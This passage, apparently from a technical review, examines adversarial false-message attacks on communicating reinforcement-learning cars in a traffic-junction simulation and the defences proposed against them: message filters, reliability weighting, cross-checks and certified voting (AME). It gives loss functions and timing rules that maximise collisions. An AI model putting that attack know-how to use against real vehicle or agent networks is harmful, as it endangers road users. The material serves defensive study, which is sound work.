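weighted: L_w = Σ D(a) · log( e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b) ) / Σ D(a), where D(a) = Q(best) − Q(a)

The fractions are softmax probabilities, as in CommNet, although a Q-learning car takes the action with the higher value. The untargeted loss, used in earlier attacks, rises when the car's top-rated action becomes less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. The maximum loss rises when the action that was rated lowest becomes more likely. The weighted loss counts each alternative in proportion to how far it was rated below the top action.

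If a vehicle has three options worth −0.15, −0.2 and −9, an attacker using the untargeted loss can succeed by making it choose the second, which is only 0.05 worse for the team than the first. An attacker using the maximum loss aims for the third option, and the weighted loss gives that option more than 99 per cent of the weight.

The formula for L_m above follows the paper's written description. The formula printed in both the paper and its conference abstract has the largest difference D in place of Q(worst). This is probably a misprint, because an attacker who maximised it would widen the gap and make the victim surer of its original choice.

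With only two actions, the weighted and maximum losses are the same, because the better action has a difference of zero and the other gets all the weight. The modest differences between their results at the junction must therefore come from chance or implementation details.

### Which message, which car and which moment

Standen and colleagues also use the gradient to decide where to strike. For each message that a car receives, they add up the absolute sizes of the gradient over all its numbers:

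P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂mₖ|

where i is the receiving car, j is the sender and mₖ is the k-th number in the message. A large total means that a small change to this message would raise the loss a lot. The attacker selects the messages with the largest totals, picks the car whose selected messages have the largest sum, and attacks only if that sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold therefore determines how often it attacks.

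The comparison attacks use timing rules from earlier work on single agents, extended to choose a victim as well. These attacks pick messages at random and use the untargeted loss. One rule attacks where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is largest, and another where the best Q-value is highest. A third uses the ratio max(Q) / (1 + min(Q)), and a fourth uses the skew of the Q-values.

The table shows collisions per episode when cars share observations, and the proportion of attacked steps in which the victim changed its action. Each cell lists results for attacks on about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of steps.

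| Attack | Collisions, small map | Action changed, small map | Collisions, large map | Action changed, large map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | – | 0.14 | – |
| Gradient, maximum loss | 0.20 / 0.83 / 1.64 | 39 / 55 / 63% | 11.9 / 18.0 / 14.1 | 99 / 99 / 99% |
| Gradient, weighted loss | 0.24 / 0.73 / 1.63 | 39 / 54 / 63% | 13.6 / 17.3 / 15.3 | 99 / 99 / 99% |
| Older rule, largest gap | 0.15 / 0.65 / 1.48 | 23 / 38 / 54% | 8.1 / 15.2 / 22.0 | 96 / 96 / 96% |
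| Older rule, highest best value | 0.13 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 94 / 91 / 92% | 3.8 / 2.8 / 1.5 | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Older rule, ratio | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.17 | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Older rule, skew | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.22 | 100 / 100 / 100% |

On the large map, the new attacks raised collisions from 0.14 per episode to between 12 and 18. The largest-gap rule caused even more at the highest attack rate, 22 per episode. The small map showed the same pattern, with collisions rising from 0.01 to about 1.6 per episode.

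The 22 collisions may include the same crash counted more than once. If the simulator counts at every step, as in the original version of the task, two cars that stay in the same cell for three steps add three to the total.

The attacks also increased delay. Under attack, the large-map team had 22 collisions and scored −261.1. It lost 220 points to collisions and the other 41 to delay, compared with about 27 lost to delay without an attack.

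Choosing which messages to send added little to the attack on the large map. At the middle attack rate with the maximum loss, random messages did slightly more harm than ranked ones, leaving the team with a reward of −227.7 rather than −218.4. On the small map at the same rate, ranking helped the attacker, and the team's reward was −9.8 with ranked messages and −7.5 with random ones. The choice of car and moment had a far greater effect.

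Standen and colleagues report in their conference abstract that their attack had the greatest impact in half of the thirty scenarios, which covered all the games, communication methods and attack rates. In that half, it improved on the older attacks by an average of 42 per cent. The largest-gap result shows that it isn't the best attack everywhere, and they don't claim that it is.

None of these cars had a defence, so the collision counts show what a strong attacker can do to cars that accept any numbers they receive. Standen and colleagues say that correcting each message to the nearest valid one could protect RIAL, and also observation sharing when the observations are discrete.

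### Why a changed action is often harmless

On the large map, an attacker using the ratio rule changed the victim's action in 100 per cent of attacked steps, rounded to the nearest per cent. Yet collisions rose only from 0.14 per episode without an attack to about 0.17, and the team's reward fell by about one point, a tenth of the penalty for a single collision. On the small map, the largest-gap rule changed the action in only 23 to 54 per cent of attacked steps but caused far more collisions than the ratio rule.

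If a false message makes a car brake once on an empty road, the attack counts as a success, but the car loses very little and other cars may not be affected. To cause a collision, a false message must arrive when the car would otherwise have braked for another road user.

The ratio rule is poor at finding such moments, probably because of how its formula handles negative Q-values. Q-values in this task are mostly negative because every reward is a penalty. If a car about to enter an occupied crossing has values of −0.15 for brake and −9 for gas, its ratio is −0.15 / (1 − 9), or about 0.02. A car with values of −0.9 and −1.01, for which the choice barely matters, has a ratio of −0.9 / (1 − 1.01), or 90. An attacker following this rule would attack the second car. The skew rule is even worse. It depends on the difference between the mean and the median, which are always equal when there are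 only two values, so every car gets a score of zero at every moment.

The untargeted loss has a similar weakness when its gradient decides the timing. With two actions, the losses depend only on the gap g:

L_u = log(1 + e^−g)

L_m = −log(1 + e^g)

Their slopes, ignoring the sign, are

|dL_u / dg| = 1 / (1 + e^g)

|dL_m / dg| = e^g / (1 + e^g)

The gradient with respect to a message is this slope multiplied by the message's effect on the gap. The table shows how strongly each loss would mark three different moments for attack if a message had the same effect on the gap at each one.

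| Moment | Gap g | Slope, untargeted loss | Slope, maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty road (gas −0.1, brake −0.15) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate preference | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Occupied crossing (gas −9, brake −0.15) | 8.85 | 0.00014 | 0.9999 |

With the untargeted loss, the almost empty road scores about 3,400 times as high as the occupied crossing. With the maximum loss, the occupied crossing scores about twice as high as the almost empty road. An attacker using the untargeted loss will strike where the car's choice between actions is close, because a close choice is easy to change, and in a well-trained car it usually means that either action would do. This explanation is inferred from the formulas; Standen and colleagues did not measure it.

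Their results support it. With the same gradient method but the untargeted loss, the reward on the large map was about −31 at every attack rate, compared with −28.2 without an attack. That difference is less than a third of the penalty for one collision. With the maximum or weighted loss, the reward fell to between −152 and −228.

The untargeted loss did more harm on the small map than on the larger one. At the highest attack rate, it lowered the reward from −1.3 to about −9.6, while the maximum loss lowered it to around −18. A likely reason is that the small map has fewer potential victims. With up to twenty cars, at least one is nearly always unsure what to do, but with up to five, an attacker who strikes at three steps in four must sometimes pick a car that faces a real conflict.

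The largest-gap rule also uses the untargeted loss to craft the change to the message, but it chooses the car and the moment by the size of the gap, and it produced the 22 collisions. With two actions, all the losses rise as the gap shrinks, so they push the message in the same direction. Whether an attack does damage here depends mostly on when it happens and which car it targets.

The same slopes may explain why the largest-gap rule beat the new attacks at the highest rate. For the maximum loss, the slope is already 0.98 at a gap of 4, so it barely distinguishes a decision worth 4 points from one worth 9. Above that gap, the attacker's choice depends on how easily a message can move the gap, while the largest-gap rule still picks the decision with the most at stake. The largest-gap rule changes slightly fewer actions (96 per cent against 99), but this difference mattered little on the large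 map.

### RIAL cars barely reacted

Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on RIAL teams and got very different results. On the large map, the teams had 0.16 collisions per episode without an attack and between 0.03 and 0.67 with one. Under the new gradient attacks, they had 0.11 to 0.19. On the small map, collisions never rose above 0.01 per episode.

The victims rarely changed their actions. Standen and colleagues tested eight timing rules at three attack rates on the large map. In 15 of the 24 combinations, the share of changed actions rounded to zero, and the highest share was 21 per cent. On the small map, the ratio rule changed at least half of the actions but caused no measurable rise in collisions.

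The worst result, 0.67 collisions, came from the ratio rule at the highest attack rate, even though the share of changed actions there also rounds to zero. The false messages may have altered what the victim remembered or sent next, with effects that appeared only later.

Differences between the episodes could also explain these results. Standen and colleagues sorted episodes by the share of steps in which the attacker attacked, and the timing rule depends on the victim's Q-values. If crowded episodes trigger the ratio rule more often, the group with the most attacks will contain more crowded episodes, which have more collisions anyway. Another rule may trigger more often in less crowded episodes, which could explain why collisions fell to 0.03 under it. Running the timing rule without changing any messages, then sorting the episodes in the same way, could test this. Such a bias could matter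 for a difference of half a collision, but it could hardly account for a rise from 0.14 to 22.

Standen and colleagues set the thresholds using episodes without attacks. They acknowledge that the attack rate is hard to control, because an attack changes the traffic and therefore the Q-values that determine when the next attack happens.

### Four possible reasons

RIAL's small set of symbols may have protected the cars, since the permitted shift moves a message at most halfway from one symbol to the next. The same shift may go much further when cars share observations. If a car reports each cell as 0 for empty and 1 for occupied, changing one entry completely takes a shift of exactly 1, which is the most the limit allows, so an attacker could send a fully false report about one cell. Standen and colleagues expect attacks of a fixed size to become weaker as observations get larger, and they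 don't claim that their results extend to other communication methods, delayed messages or noisy channels.

Another possibility is that the cars barely used the messages. When Foerster and colleagues introduced RIAL, they explained that it makes a useful code hard to learn. A sender earns a reward for a helpful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and a receiver can't learn to interpret it until senders use it consistently. RIAL gives the sender no direct feedback about how its message affected the receiver.

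The cars in this test could see nearby traffic, and Su and colleagues' sighted cars had hardly needed messages. The RIAL team also did well on the large map, with a clean reward of −25.8 against −28.2 for observation sharing. Its four symbols can carry only two bits per message, which might have been enough, or the cars might have relied mostly on sight.

These two explanations overlap. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested how well a separate network could predict an agent's action from the messages that agent received. Predictions were generally better with larger vocabularies, and best with continuous messages. A four-symbol vocabulary may therefore make cars harder to deceive partly because they rely less on messages. Lee and colleagues go further and propose agents that exchange messages only in training, then act on their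 own observations. Such cars can't be misled by radio, but they also can't receive true warnings that way.

Standen and colleagues discuss imperfect training more than any other explanation. They assume that a car's Q-values are accurate, so that its preferred action is the best one. If so, no attack could improve the team's performance, but some did, including the gradient attack that reduced RIAL's collisions from 0.16 to 0.11. They suggest that the teams had learned policies that were good but not the best available, so forcing a different action sometimes improved the result. They list this as a limitation of the study. Inaccurate Q-values can explain why a changed action does no harm, but not why the victims so seldom changed their actions.

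The attack may often have targeted the victim's messages instead of its driving. A RIAL car has Q-values for two driving actions and four message symbols, and Standen and colleagues count both kinds as actions when they apply the timing rules. If the losses also covered all six values, the "worst action" could often have been a symbol. Rerunning the attack with only the values for gas and brake would show whether this made it less effective.

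### A control experiment

To tell the other three explanations apart, an experimenter could take a trained RIAL team and replace true symbols with other valid ones. At each step, the experimenter would change one incoming symbol at a time, keep everything else the same, and record whether the car switches between gas and brake. A car that hears four others has 12 possible replacements (4 × 3), and a car that hears nineteen has 57, so the experimenter could test them all without using a gradient. The experimenter would then keep the most harmful replacement and count the collisions.

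This measures positive listening, which means that messages influence the receiver's behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from positive signalling, which means that messages are related to what the sender sees or does. They trained agents on simple matrix games and found a case where messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Likewise, a RIAL car could send a certain symbol whenever it approached a crossing, and an observer might mistake this for a working code even if no other car reacted.

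Their measure of listening is the causal influence of communication. For one receiver in one situation it is

CIC = Σ p(a, m) · log₂[ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

summed over all actions a and messages m, and then averaged over many situations. Lowe and colleagues write the formula with a logarithm of unspecified base, and base 2 gives the answer in bits. Say a sender uses two symbols equally often. If the car always brakes for one and drives for the other, the result is 1 bit. If it brakes for both, the result is 0.

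The calculation has to hold the situation fixed. "The crossing is occupied" should make an approaching car brake, while a car that has just left the crossing should drive on. If many situations were pooled, the symbol would seem to have no effect on driving, even if every car responded to it correctly.

Switching the messages off is a weaker test. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that the drop in reward after removing the channel does not adequately measure how useful the communication was. One problem is that a network needs some input in place of the missing message. In *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (2021), traffic-light controllers had learned to share information, and the researchers replaced their messages with the default that a controller produces when it sees no vehicles. In light traffic, the controllers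 did about as well as before. In the heaviest traffic, where the default was in effect a false report of an empty road, they did worse than controllers that had never communicated.

A team trained without any messages avoids this problem and shows how well cars can do by sight alone. Cars without a view depend less on messages in Ding and colleagues' medium map, where traffic is light, than in Weil and colleagues' set-up, where most episodes without messages end in failure. If a RIAL team stayed safe under attack in Weil and colleagues' set-up, that would be much stronger evidence that symbols protect the team.

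| When valid symbols change | Cars trained without messages | Likely explanation for RIAL's results |
|---|---|---|
| Victims change their actions and collisions rise | clearly worse than RIAL | The attacker's limit of 1 was too small to reach another symbol |
| Victims rarely change their actions | about as good as RIAL | The cars scarcely use messages |
| Victims change their actions but collisions stay level or fall | either | The Q-values are inaccurate, or the changes come at harmless moments |

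The last row still has two possible explanations. The experimenter could separate them by copying the simulation at the moment the action changes, then running one copy with the original action and the other with the new one. If the action that the car rated much worse often turns out as well or better, the Q-values are wrong. If the car rated both actions almost equally and they lead to the same result, the moment was harmless.

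## Can a car recognise a false message and repair or discount it?

A receiving car could identify false messages and replace them with its best guess at the truth, or it could give suspicious messages less influence on its driving. The main example of the first approach was tested on the traffic-junction benchmark, while the main examples of the second were tested on other tasks.

### Flag a message, then rebuild it

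Xue and colleagues use a filter with two neural networks to check messages before the receiver combines them. The detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and the filter flags the message at random with that probability. The reconstructor then takes each flagged message and outputs a replacement. The receiver combines the replacements with the unflagged messages and drives as usual.

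Training maximises

J = E[Σᵢ min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)] + β₁ · E[y · log h(m)] − β₂ · E[(m_true − g(m))²]

where h is the detector and g the reconstructor. The first term is the PPO formula from the attack, but now a higher team reward counts as success, so training makes flagging decisions more likely if they helped the team. The second term compares the detector's output with y, the correct label for each message. Xue and colleagues added it because the reward alone gives too little guidance when there are so many possible messages. The third term penalises the reconstructor for the squared distance between its output and the message before the attack. The reconstructor also practises on honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

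The second and third terms require knowing which messages are false and what the malicious car would otherwise have sent. The experimenter has this information because they create the false messages in the simulator, but a real car would not have it. Its manufacturer would have to train the filter in simulation and hope that real attackers send similar false messages.

The reconstructor also can't recover the truth unless the flagged message, its only input, still contains some trace of it. A fixed attacker that adds false content to a true message may do so in a regular way, which a network can learn to reverse. But suppose the true message is 1 when the crossing is clear and −1 when it is occupied, each half the time, and the malicious car always sends 1. The message then contains no information about the crossing, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0. *Robust Communicative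 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* similarly objects to repairing messages because useful ones contain something the receiver doesn't know, which an attacker may have replaced.

### How well the filter works at the junction

The table gives TarMAC's success rates with one malicious car, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five runs in brackets.

| Map | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
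|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% (99.8–100) | 87.2% (82.5–91.9) | 96.4% (95.0–97.8) |
| Hard | 94.9% (94.7–95.1) | 88.8% (81.5–96.0) | 93.2% (85.1–101.3) |

On both maps, the filter recovered a little under three-quarters of the average loss. The intervals with and without the filter are clearly separate on the easy map, but they overlap over most of their length on the hard map, so these runs don't establish that the filter helped there. The upper limit of 101.3 per cent, which is impossible for a success rate, comes from putting the same margin on both sides of an average of five widely spread runs.

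The junction results don't include a score for the filter when every car is honest, so the cost of false alarms is unknown.

Xue and colleagues also disabled each part of the filter in turn, in one scenario for each of their three communication systems. The agents recovered poorly when random messages replaced the reconstructor's output, and also did poorly when the filter had no detector and rebuilt the message of a randomly chosen agent. The first comparison favours the reconstructor, because a random message can itself do harm. Replacing each flagged message with the average honest message would better test whether reconstruction is worthwhile.

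### When the attacker trains again

The attacker in the junction tests was fixed and did not adapt to the defence. In the hunting game, Xue and colleagues retrained the attacker against the finished filter, and performance fell again, by 20 to 30 per cent. That was more than half the loss the original attack had caused with no filter. A StarCraft II team also won far fewer battles once its attacker had adapted.

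Their answer is R-MACRL, which trains many attackers and many filters. It treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the team loses, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a small set of attackers and a small set of filters.
2. Run every attacker against every filter and enter the team's average return in a table.
3. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of mixtures, one of filters and one of attackers, where neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture.
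4. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers. These are the best responses.
5. Add both to their sets, fill in the missing entries of the table and return to step 3. Stop when the best responses are already in the sets, or after a fixed number of rounds.

An invented table with two filters and two attackers shows why a mixture helps:

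| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | −4 | −8 |
| Filter B | −7 | −5 |

A team that always uses filter A can score as low as −8, and one that always uses filter B can score as low as −7. If the team picks A a third of the time and B otherwise, it averages −6 against either attacker. The next round trains a new attacker against this mixture. If that attacker can push the average below −6, it becomes a new column in the table, and the team needs a new mixture.

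At the junction, R-MACRL did slightly better than a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The team's return was −4.08 with R-MACRL and −4.24 with the single filter on the easy map, and −9.33 and −9.80 on the hard one. The confidence intervals don't overlap on either map. If the penalty for a collision is the usual 10 points, the gains equal one fewer collision in about every 60 episodes on the easy map and about every 20 on the hard one. The gains could equally come from shorter delays, since Xue and colleagues report no success rates for this comparison.

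The scale of these returns is also uncertain. With two malicious cars, the same comparison gives −0.70 against −0.80 on the easy map and −0.90 against −1.00 on the hard one. A second malicious car should make the returns worse, so the figures for one and two malicious cars are very unlikely to be in the same units. The largest improvement came in the harder hunting game, where the return rose from 31.9 to 35.4.

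R-MACRL trains the filter against more kinds of false messages, but its equilibrium covers only the attackers found during training. Each best response is learned imperfectly, so an attacker with a larger network or more training might still find a false message that gets past every filter in the mixture.

### Comparing messages with each other

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, had already tried discounting messages without repairing them. Their agents send compressed versions of what they observe. Nearby agents observe related parts of the world, so their honest messages should be related too. The receiver estimates how closely related they should be using a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how strongly values at different places tend to agree.

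The receiver compares three explanations for each message: it is true, it describes a believable scene unrelated to the sender's surroundings, or it describes something unrealistic. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the message is true, and weights the message by that probability.

In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and decided together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. A single malicious agent trained without knowledge of the filter cut accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the filter restored it to 75 per cent. When the malicious agent was trained with full knowledge of the filter, accuracy fell to 64 per cent. With a simpler filter that judged each message separately, as Xue and colleagues' detector does, accuracy fell to 54 per cent against an attacker trained to beat it, so comparing messages helped.

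The receiver's filter must also allow for enough agents sending false messages. When three of eight agents did so, accuracy was 52 per cent with the filter set for at most one and 71 per cent with it set for up to three.

### Giving a doubtful message less weight

ADMAC, the system in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, judges each message against what the receiver has observed. The paper calls this active defence. In its example search task, a message gives the target's position, but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing.

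An ADMAC agent first scores its possible actions using only its own observations and memory. It then works out a separate set of scores from each message, combined with its current observation. A reliability estimator, another neural network, gives each message a weight w between 0 and 1. The agent adds everything up:

total scores = own scores + Σⱼ wⱼ · (scores from message j)

Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. In CommNet and TarMAC, the messages are mixed before they pass through further network layers, so the effect of reducing one message is hard to predict. In ADMAC, lowering a message's weight always reduces the probability of the action that message most supports, and the paper includes a proof of this.

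Suppose a car at a junction uses this rule, and its own view favours gas over brake by 0.5. An honest warning shifts the balance by 4 towards brake, and a false all-clear shifts it by 6 towards gas. With full weight on both messages, gas leads by 2.5 and the car drives 92 per cent of the time. If the estimator gives the false message a weight of 0.1, brake leads by 2.9 and the car drives only 5 per cent of the time. Without the honest warning, the car drives 62 per cent of the time even if the false message has a weight of zero, because discounting that message restores the car's own lead of 0.5 for gas but does not supply the missing information.

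The estimator learns from about 300,000 messages. To produce them, the researchers train the team with true messages only, then replace between half and two-thirds of the messages (the paper gives both figures) with random ones or with ones calculated from the agents' networks. They label a message reliable if it favours the action that the agent would most likely have chosen without any interference, so some false messages are labelled reliable and some true ones unreliable. These labels would also be unavailable on a road, because they require knowing what the car would have done if every message had been true.

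None of ADMAC's three test tasks involves driving. In Food Collector, five agents look for food in a square field and share the coordinates of any they find but can't use. In Predator Prey, they search a 10 by 10 grid for a stationary prey. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs another agent to collect it.

The researchers measured how many steps the team needed to finish under four attacks: random noise, the worst of ten random messages, and two methods that use the network's gradient. ADMAC did better overall than undefended TarMAC, a team trained under attack, and a system that follows the consensus of the messages. The results are shown as graphs, averaged over five trained models with 500 episodes each. The team did better still with a hypothetical estimator that never made mistakes, so errors in judging messages accounted for part of the remaining damage.

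An agent's memory is also more useful in these tasks than it would be at a junction. A square with no prey in it stays that way, but a car may have entered a crossing that was empty ten steps ago.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors do well in some settings, but those settings don't resemble two cars approaching a crossing. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) trained detectors for language models that solve problems by debating. The detectors found close to 100 per cent of malicious agents within two rounds of debate. Agents in a debate have arguments to examine and time to do so, while a car may have to act on a single message.

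*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tries to detect faulty lights among simulated traffic lights that learn to communicate. The method looks for unusual patterns in each light's behaviour and in how the lights weight their links to each other. Its score is the chance that a faulty light looks more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a grid of 100 lights, with a tenth of them stuck on one phase, the method scored 0.98. When the faulty lights instead worked from inverted queue information, which is closer to lying, the same version averaged only 0.57 across different shares of faulty lights.

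The detector was also given the share of faulty lights in advance. Disconnecting the suspected lights from the network did not reliably help, and it made traffic significantly worse under one random-noise attack. The analysis uses a complete run of the simulation, so it could identify a bad sender for later runs but couldn't prevent the first collision.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, change the message format instead of trying to detect dishonest senders. Agents encode facts such as position and health in long vectors that stay readable when noise alters some of the numbers. This helped in search and combat games, but a malicious car could encode a false position as easily as a true one.

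### What can a car check when it cannot see?

Suppose again that cars A and B are each one cell short of the crossing and can't see each other. B sends the message it would normally send from the far side. If no other car reports on that road, everything A sees, remembers and receives could be the same as if B really were there, so any detector would have to give the same answer in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that if a filter hardly harms honest teams, a capable attacker can get past it by making its messages similar enough to honest ones. The ADMAC paper also acknowledges that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information that the receiver can't get elsewhere.

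Real vehicles can also use their own sensors as evidence. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes comparing a claimed position with the receiver's lidar, radar and cameras, and claims that no existing V2X intrusion detector does so. This could expose a false message about a car in plain view, but it can't do much about a message describing a hidden one. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) sets the chance of detecting a completely hidden object with onboard sensors to zero, so the sensors would detect nothing there whether the message was true or false.

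Radio signals can help a car check a report without a line of sight. In *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), the receiver uses a sender's signal to estimate its distance and drops the report if the claimed position doesn't fit. This check would catch a sender pretending to be much nearer than it is. But the cells before and after the crossing are equally far from A, so B's lie would pass. The check also fails for forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

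A car may be able to detect a false message by comparing it with reports from other cars. In simulations for *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a vehicle received an average of 2.8 messages about the same object from different vehicles. Two correct reports could outvote one false one, though on a quiet road there may be no other car to report the object. Reports can also conflict when no car is deliberately sending false ones. In the same study, satellite-positioning errors alone were enough to make the receiver detect vehicles that did not exist, so a contradiction is weak evidence that a message is deliberately false.

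In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) have the receiver trust a sender less if the sender's next action doesn't fit the observation it reported. They tested this on agents exploring a grid. The receiver has to see the sender, and at a blind crossing A would first see B when B was already in the way. Trust also starts at its maximum, so the receiver believes a sender's first lie.

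*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) considers attackers who try to evade a detector by exploiting gaps in the data caused by blocked views, or by removing data themselves.

If A has no way to check the message, it can only consider how common such lies are. Suppose B is equally likely to be about to enter the crossing or not. Honest cars report this correctly, while a share s of cars always send "clear". After a "clear" message, the chance that B is about to enter is

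(s / 2) / (s / 2 + 1 / 2) = s / (1 + s)

Once s exceeds roughly 1.5 per cent, or one car in 66, this risk is high enough to justify braking for one step. A should then brake even after a "clear" message, so the message no longer saves it any time.

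## What can be guaranteed when some of the messages are false?

A car that cannot tell which message is false can still limit how much any one message affects its driving. Some ways of doing this allow a certificate, a mathematically proven guarantee about a decision that holds for every attack within stated limits, including attacks no one has tried yet. Retraining the attacker helped it against Xue and colleagues' filter, but it does not help against a certificate unless the new attack goes beyond those limits.

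AME's guarantee holds when a few messages are completely false, while CroMAC's holds when every message is false by a tiny amount.

### Voting on small groups of messages

AME stands for ablated message ensemble, where "ablated" means that some messages are left out. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a car receives N − 1 messages and that an attacker can replace up to C of them with anything. C must be less than (N − 1)/2, so true messages are always in the majority.

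The cars train with true messages only. At each step, a car picks k of its messages at random and acts on those and its own history. Once training is over, it makes each decision as follows:

1. List every possible group of k messages.
2. Run the policy once for each group and record the action it chooses.
3. If the actions are discrete, such as gas and brake, take the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a speed, take the median.

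Suppose a car receives nine messages, two of them false. Taken singly, 7 of the 9 messages (78 per cent) are true. If the car groups them in pairs, 21 of the 36 possible pairs (58 per cent) contain only true messages. With groups of three, the share falls to 35 of 84 (42 per cent), so most of the votes come from groups with at least one false message.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem refers to a benign action set, which contains every action that the policy would choose based on some group of k messages if the attacker had changed nothing.

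For discrete actions, let u_max be the number of votes for the winning action. The condition is

u_max > (N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of groups of k that can be formed from n messages. The right-hand side counts the groups with at least one false message. If the condition holds, the winning action belongs to the benign action set. The proof is short: the winner has more votes than there are contaminated groups, so at least one group of true messages must have voted for it. In the example with pairs, the winner needs at least 16 of the 36 votes.

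For continuous actions, the condition is

(N−1−C choose k) > ½ · (N−1 choose k)

so more than half of the groups must contain only true messages. Each number in the chosen action then lies between the lowest and highest values for that number in the benign action set. A median can't fall outside the range of the true groups if they supply more than half of the values.

A designer can check the continuous condition in advance, because it depends only on N, C and k. The discrete condition also depends on how the votes are split, so the car has to check it at every step. When the only choices are gas and brake, the condition is always met, because the winner gets at least 18 of 36 votes, more than the 16 required.

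The table shows what happens with nine messages as the groups get larger.

| Messages per group | Groups | Groups with only true messages, if 2 are false | Most false messages allowed by the continuous condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 78% | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 58% | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 42% | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 28% | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Larger groups let the policy combine more information, but each false message then reaches a larger share of the votes. With a group size of nine, there is only one group, so the car drives as it would without the defense. In a food-collecting game, Sun and colleagues found that larger groups raised the reward when all messages were true but increased the risk when two were false. They recommend the largest group size k that satisfies the continuous condition.

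With few cars, there are few options for how many messages a car can act on at once. On the easy junction map, a car hears at most four others, and if one of them sends a false message, exactly half of the possible pairs of messages contain no false one. The condition requires more than half, so the car would have to act on one message at a time. If it hears only two cars, AME can't tolerate even one false message.

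With many cars, the number of groups becomes a problem. For 19 messages with one false, the condition allows groups of nine, and there are 92,378 such groups. AME can use a random sample of groups instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. In the nine-message example, a car that samples 9 of the 36 pairs has a majority of true pairs 72 per cent of the time. The chance of having that majority at every one of 40 steps is about two in a million. The car may still choose well without a guarantee. In the food game, AME beat the undefended policy even with one random pair per decision.

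### A certified decision can still cause a collision

In the blind crossing example, suppose car A receives nine messages, all true. B reports that it is about to enter the crossing, and the other eight cars report on other roads. Suppose also that A's policy chooses to brake when a pair of messages contains a warning and chooses gas otherwise. B's warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so gas wins by 28 votes to 8 and A drives into B.

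The certificate is valid throughout. Gas has far more than 16 votes, and it belongs to the benign action set because the policy chose it when given pairs of true messages. The theorem guarantees that the policy would choose the action given some group of true messages, but here most of those groups leave out the one message that matters.

A more cautious policy might brake unless a pair confirms that the crossing is clear. But if only B can confirm this, 28 pairs lack the confirmation and vote to brake, so A waits at an empty crossing.

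AME stops false alarms. If two malicious cars send false warnings, the warnings appear in 15 pairs and lose the vote. Two true warnings would lose by the same count, because the method only counts votes. Even with no attacker, at least three cars would have to send a warning for it to win. If two malicious cars could make every pair they belong to vote for gas, five of the seven honest cars would have to send the warning.

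Sun and colleagues designed AME for messages that overlap enough that different groups of them lead to similar actions. Position reports from hidden cars hardly overlap, since each car reports mainly on itself. Shared sensor data may overlap more, because several cars can see the same object.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the guarantee for continuous actions: in extreme cases, the range of actions suggested by true messages can include unsafe ones. If true messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, as in their example, 45 is also safe. But if half of the groups at a crossing suggest stopping and half suggest crossing at 30, the median of 15 lies within the range and could leave the car in the middle of the junction.

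They also prove guarantees for the total reward. For discrete actions, if both conditions hold at every step, the reward under attack is no lower than the worst that the policy could get from randomly drawn groups of true messages. If the policy sometimes crashes with true messages, that worst case includes crashes. For continuous actions, the guarantee is

value under attack ≥ clean value − (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

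Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the permitted range, ε_P measures how differently the world can develop after them, and V_max is the largest possible value, ignoring its sign. If one permitted action causes a 10-point collision and another avoids it, ε_R is at least 10. With γ at 0.99, the formula subtracts at least 1,000 points. Ten cars that stand still for a whole junction episode lose only 82 points, so the guarantee would be useless for the junction task. The guarantee is informative for tasks where slightly different actions have similar results.

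Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. In the example above, A's computer could correctly display "certified" at every step until the crash.

### How AME performed in tests

None of AME's tests involves driving. FoodCollector is much like the task with the same name in ADMAC's tests, but with nine agents. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. In a third task, nine agents each see a small patch of a handwritten digit and classify the image together.

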